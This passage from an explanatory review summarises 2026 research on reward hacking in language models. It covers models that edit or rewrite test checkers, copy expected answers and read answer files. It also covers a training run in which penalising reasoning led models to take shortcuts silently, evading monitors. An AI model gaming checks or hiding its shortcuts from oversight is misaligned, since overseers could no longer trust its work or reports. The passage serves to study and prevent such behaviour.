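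The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the slower rise. A model whose constitution lacked that rule reached 59% after 60 steps, compared with 55% to 64% for models that had it. A lower starting rate may be enough to explain it. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, about half of all groups of eight answers would contain at least one for the new reward to reinforce when the model complied 8% of the time, but only 8% of groups would when it complied 1% of the time.

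A language model can retain knowledge of a rule after it stops following it. In the written reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Showing the models the constitution again reduced harmful answers in all 12 training runs that the researchers tested, but most of the effect of the new reward remained.

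### Rewards for cheating at code

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the assigned and value-grounded models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws. In some tasks, the model could edit the test cases that determined its reward. The researchers then measured hacking on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so only a hack can pass. The prompt told the models to stop and report any faulty test.

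For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks and restored the graded tests before scoring. The table shows how often each model hacked after each kind of training. The original model had hacked 3% of the time beforehand.

| Model | After exploitable tasks | After ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | Not tested |
| Assigned rules | 52% | 0.5% |
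| Value-grounded rules | 13% | 6.4% |

Practice at coding did not by itself produce much hacking. The assigned model's gap is large enough to be convincing, even though each result for ordinary tasks comes from a single training run. The value-grounded model's gap is much less certain. Its rate of 13%, compared with the assigned model's 52%, also does not show that reasons protect a rule, because Khursheed and colleagues found that the two models differed no more than repeated runs did.

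Character training had also done little to reduce hacking in code before the models trained on the exploitable tasks. On a related test built from real software projects, the character-trained models already hacked about as often as the original model. The effect of character training was clearer on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks with exploitable grading rules, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". After both had trained on the exploitable coding tasks, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original on this set. The effect of character training therefore lasted better on tasks unlike those that had rewarded hacking.

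The researchers also mixed other material into the exploitable coding tasks, either questions about the constitution, scored by the original judge, or ordinary chat. This material made up about a quarter of the text that the models generated. On the coding tests, models trained with the constitution questions hacked at least as much as those trained with chat. On School of Reward Hacks, they hacked less, at 26% for the assigned model and 24% for the value-grounded one, compared with 37% for both when trained with chat.

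Keeping the old reward available helped preserve the old skill in the robots that lifted and lowered a box. With the language models, the old reward preserved good conduct in written tasks, but the constitution questions required only single answers, with no files to edit or tests to run. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitution training in longer tasks with tools might work better.

Some rules weakened even though no later training opposed them. Before training on ordinary coding tasks, the assigned model and the value-grounded model almost always chose American companies over foreign ones. Afterwards, the assigned model did so 59.5% of the time and the value-grounded model 77%. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. Both preferences came from the same training, so testing only one could give a misleading picture of what remains. All the results come from one model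 of one size, with one run of character training for each constitution.

Other evidence suggests that good conduct lasts longer when later training does not reward its opposite. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about rules against covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information). The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, further training for performance alone made deceptive actions more common again. Khursheed and colleagues describe the loss of this improvement as slight. Both could be right if the rate rose a little from a very low level.

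### A few dishonest examples

Models can also start reward hacking during imitation training, before any reward has reinforced it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the arithmetic game Countdown. The model receives one file with some numbers and a target, and another with a program that checks the answer. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, an honest solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A dishonest model can change the target to 15 and add the numbers, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. The training reward depends on the checker, but the researchers separately record whether the answer solves the original problem.

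Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six were first trained to imitate solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. This imitation stage used the 15,599 solutions that passed the checker, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating.

After imitation, the models hardly ever hacked, but several began exploiting the checker within 100 steps of reinforcement, and two of the larger ones eventually hacked in over 96% of their attempts. When the researchers removed the dishonest examples from one of these models' imitation data and repeated the reinforcement, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The few dishonest examples had therefore left a tendency to hack that rarely showed until a reward strengthened it.

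The result did not hold for every model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, almost never hacked even after imitating the same examples, and two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples, small models started hacking earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were dishonest than when 5% were.

Imitation may also have influenced how the models hacked. A model that had imitated the dishonest examples almost always rewrote the checker, whereas a smaller model that had discovered hacking through reinforcement alone always changed the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one model of each kind and they differed in size.

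### Hacking on other coding tests

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models could see a few of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether each solution was a hack, such as code that simply returned the answers those tests expected. Its judgements showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

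In one model, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after reinforcement learning. In another, it rose from 3% to 38%. In the third, it was 3% after imitation training and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to tamper with files in Countdown, but here they copied expected answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the scoring rather than one particular trick.

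The measure could exaggerate the change, because the share of hacks among passing solutions also rises if a model gets worse at honest programming. But if the number of hacks had stayed the same, honest passes would have had to fall by about 94% to raise the share from 4% to 41%, so a loss of skill seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers got better evidence by penalising hacking during reinforcement learning on Countdown. The larger the penalty, the less the model hacked elsewhere, and its hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Practice at hacking on Countdown therefore probably caused much of the hacking on HumanEval. Hacking also carried over to new coding problems in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, even when the model no longer had the tools it had trained with. The original model's hacking rate on School of Reward Hacks rose only slightly.

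### Hacking again in the same session

A model can also repeat a hack without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which a player has a limited number of guesses to find a five-letter word. The models could browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer. The text of all earlier games stayed in each model's input, or context.

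Three models hacked in this setting, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. A model often played several games before it first opened the answer file. After that, it almost always opened the file again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

This persistence depends on the earlier text in the context, since no training took place between games. A new session without that text would start from the same weights, with no record of the hack. The Countdown models, by contrast, also hacked in separate tests.

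The comparison also doesn't show that hacking makes a model more willing to hack. Suppose a model never finds the file in half the sessions, but in the other half finds it at once and reads it before every game. The overall hacking rate is then 50%, and the rate after an earlier hack is 100%, even if the model was equally willing to cheat throughout. Showing some models where the file is before the first game would help separate willingness from knowledge. The game's instructions also didn't forbid reading other files, and the researchers counted any reading of the answer file as a hack, so some models may have first read it out of curiosity.

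### Repairing the reward

The most direct test of whether hacking persists would be to let a model learn to hack, then repair the reward and continue training. Khursheed and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues, and Roth and colleagues did not run this test. Wu and Tang (2026) come close in some ways in *From Rebound to Remedy*, but they introduced their remedies at the start of reinforcement learning.

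Wu and Tang trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their answers. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually still failed them. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, but rarely succeeded. They went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed.

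To see why hacking returned, the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner the models went back to hacking. This return resembles the resurgence seen in animals and people, but new learning explains it at least as well, because hacking could earn reward throughout and was more effective when it returned.

Wu and Tang measured how a model that had learned to hack performed when hacking was impossible. After training, Phi-4-mini, a model with 4 billion weights, rewrote the tests in 99.9% of cases when it had access to them. When the researchers removed that access, it solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without the loophole. Its score on HumanEval fell much less, from 68.2% to 57.3%. The model had evidently kept most of its programming ability but hardly used it on problems like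 the ones it had learned to hack.

The models weren't being trained during these evaluations, so the results don't show how quickly further training would restore honest solutions. Early progress might well be slow, because once the loophole is closed, a model learns to pass the tests only from groups of answers that include a success. Wu and Tang's models wrote 16 answers to each problem. If all problems were equally hard, a model with a 1.2% success rate would succeed at least once in about 18% of groups, compared with about 93% for a model with a 15.2% success rate.

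A penalty for hacking can fail for a similar reason. Khalifa and colleagues gave an honest solution a reward of 1 and reduced the reward for a hack to as little as 0.25. In a group of eight answers with one honest solution, three hacks and four failures, that penalty reduces each hack's advantage from 1 to about 0.1 and raises the honest solution's from 1 to about 2.5. But if the group contains one hack and seven failures, the hack's advantage is 2.65 with or without the penalty, because the update divides by the standard deviation. The penalty also has no effect if all eight answers are hacks.

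When applied from the start of reinforcement, these penalties kept hacking below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. But at the start, the model had only imitated a few dishonest examples and still solved many problems honestly. The same penalties might do much less for a model that already hacked 96% of the time.

Wu and Tang used a different kind of penalty. They measured patterns of activity inside the model that distinguish sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the job properly. During training, they reduced the reward for answers that scored high on this measure. Phi-4-mini finished training with a hacking rate of 24.9% instead of 99.9%, and solved 12% of the problems without access to the tests. This is evidence that the penalty partly prevented hacking.

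Further training on the faulty reward is unlikely to help. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in grid worlds where the visible reward differed from the intended goal. More training widened the gap between the two, because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before discovering safer ones. The behaviour may be even harder to correct if a model takes its own training into account. According to the LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions of themselves.

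There is therefore little evidence on repairing a reward after a language model has learned to hack it. The frozen tests suggest that hacking can leave a model doing badly once the loophole closes, but the experiments on penalties measured only how well they prevent models from learning to hack.

### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

A repaired reward can also appear to work when it has mainly changed what the model reveals. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

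Penalizing a model for shortcuts that it mentions in its reasoning can reduce open shortcuts while making silent ones more common. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty is 0.5. A shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.5, which is less than an honest attempt, so the penalty gives the model some reason to be honest. But a shortcut that it doesn't mention still earns 1.

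Counting shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues also did not train on their models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. They cite earlier OpenAI research in which training against a monitor taught models to hide their intentions.

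Hacking can become harder to detect even without such a penalty. On the coding test built from real software projects, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. When Khursheed and colleagues looked only at the 70 tasks on which every model had hacked, the monitors did about equally well on the character-trained models and the original. The character-trained models had mostly hacked on different tasks, where cheating was harder to spot, so counting only the hacks the monitors caught would have made these models look better behaved than they were.
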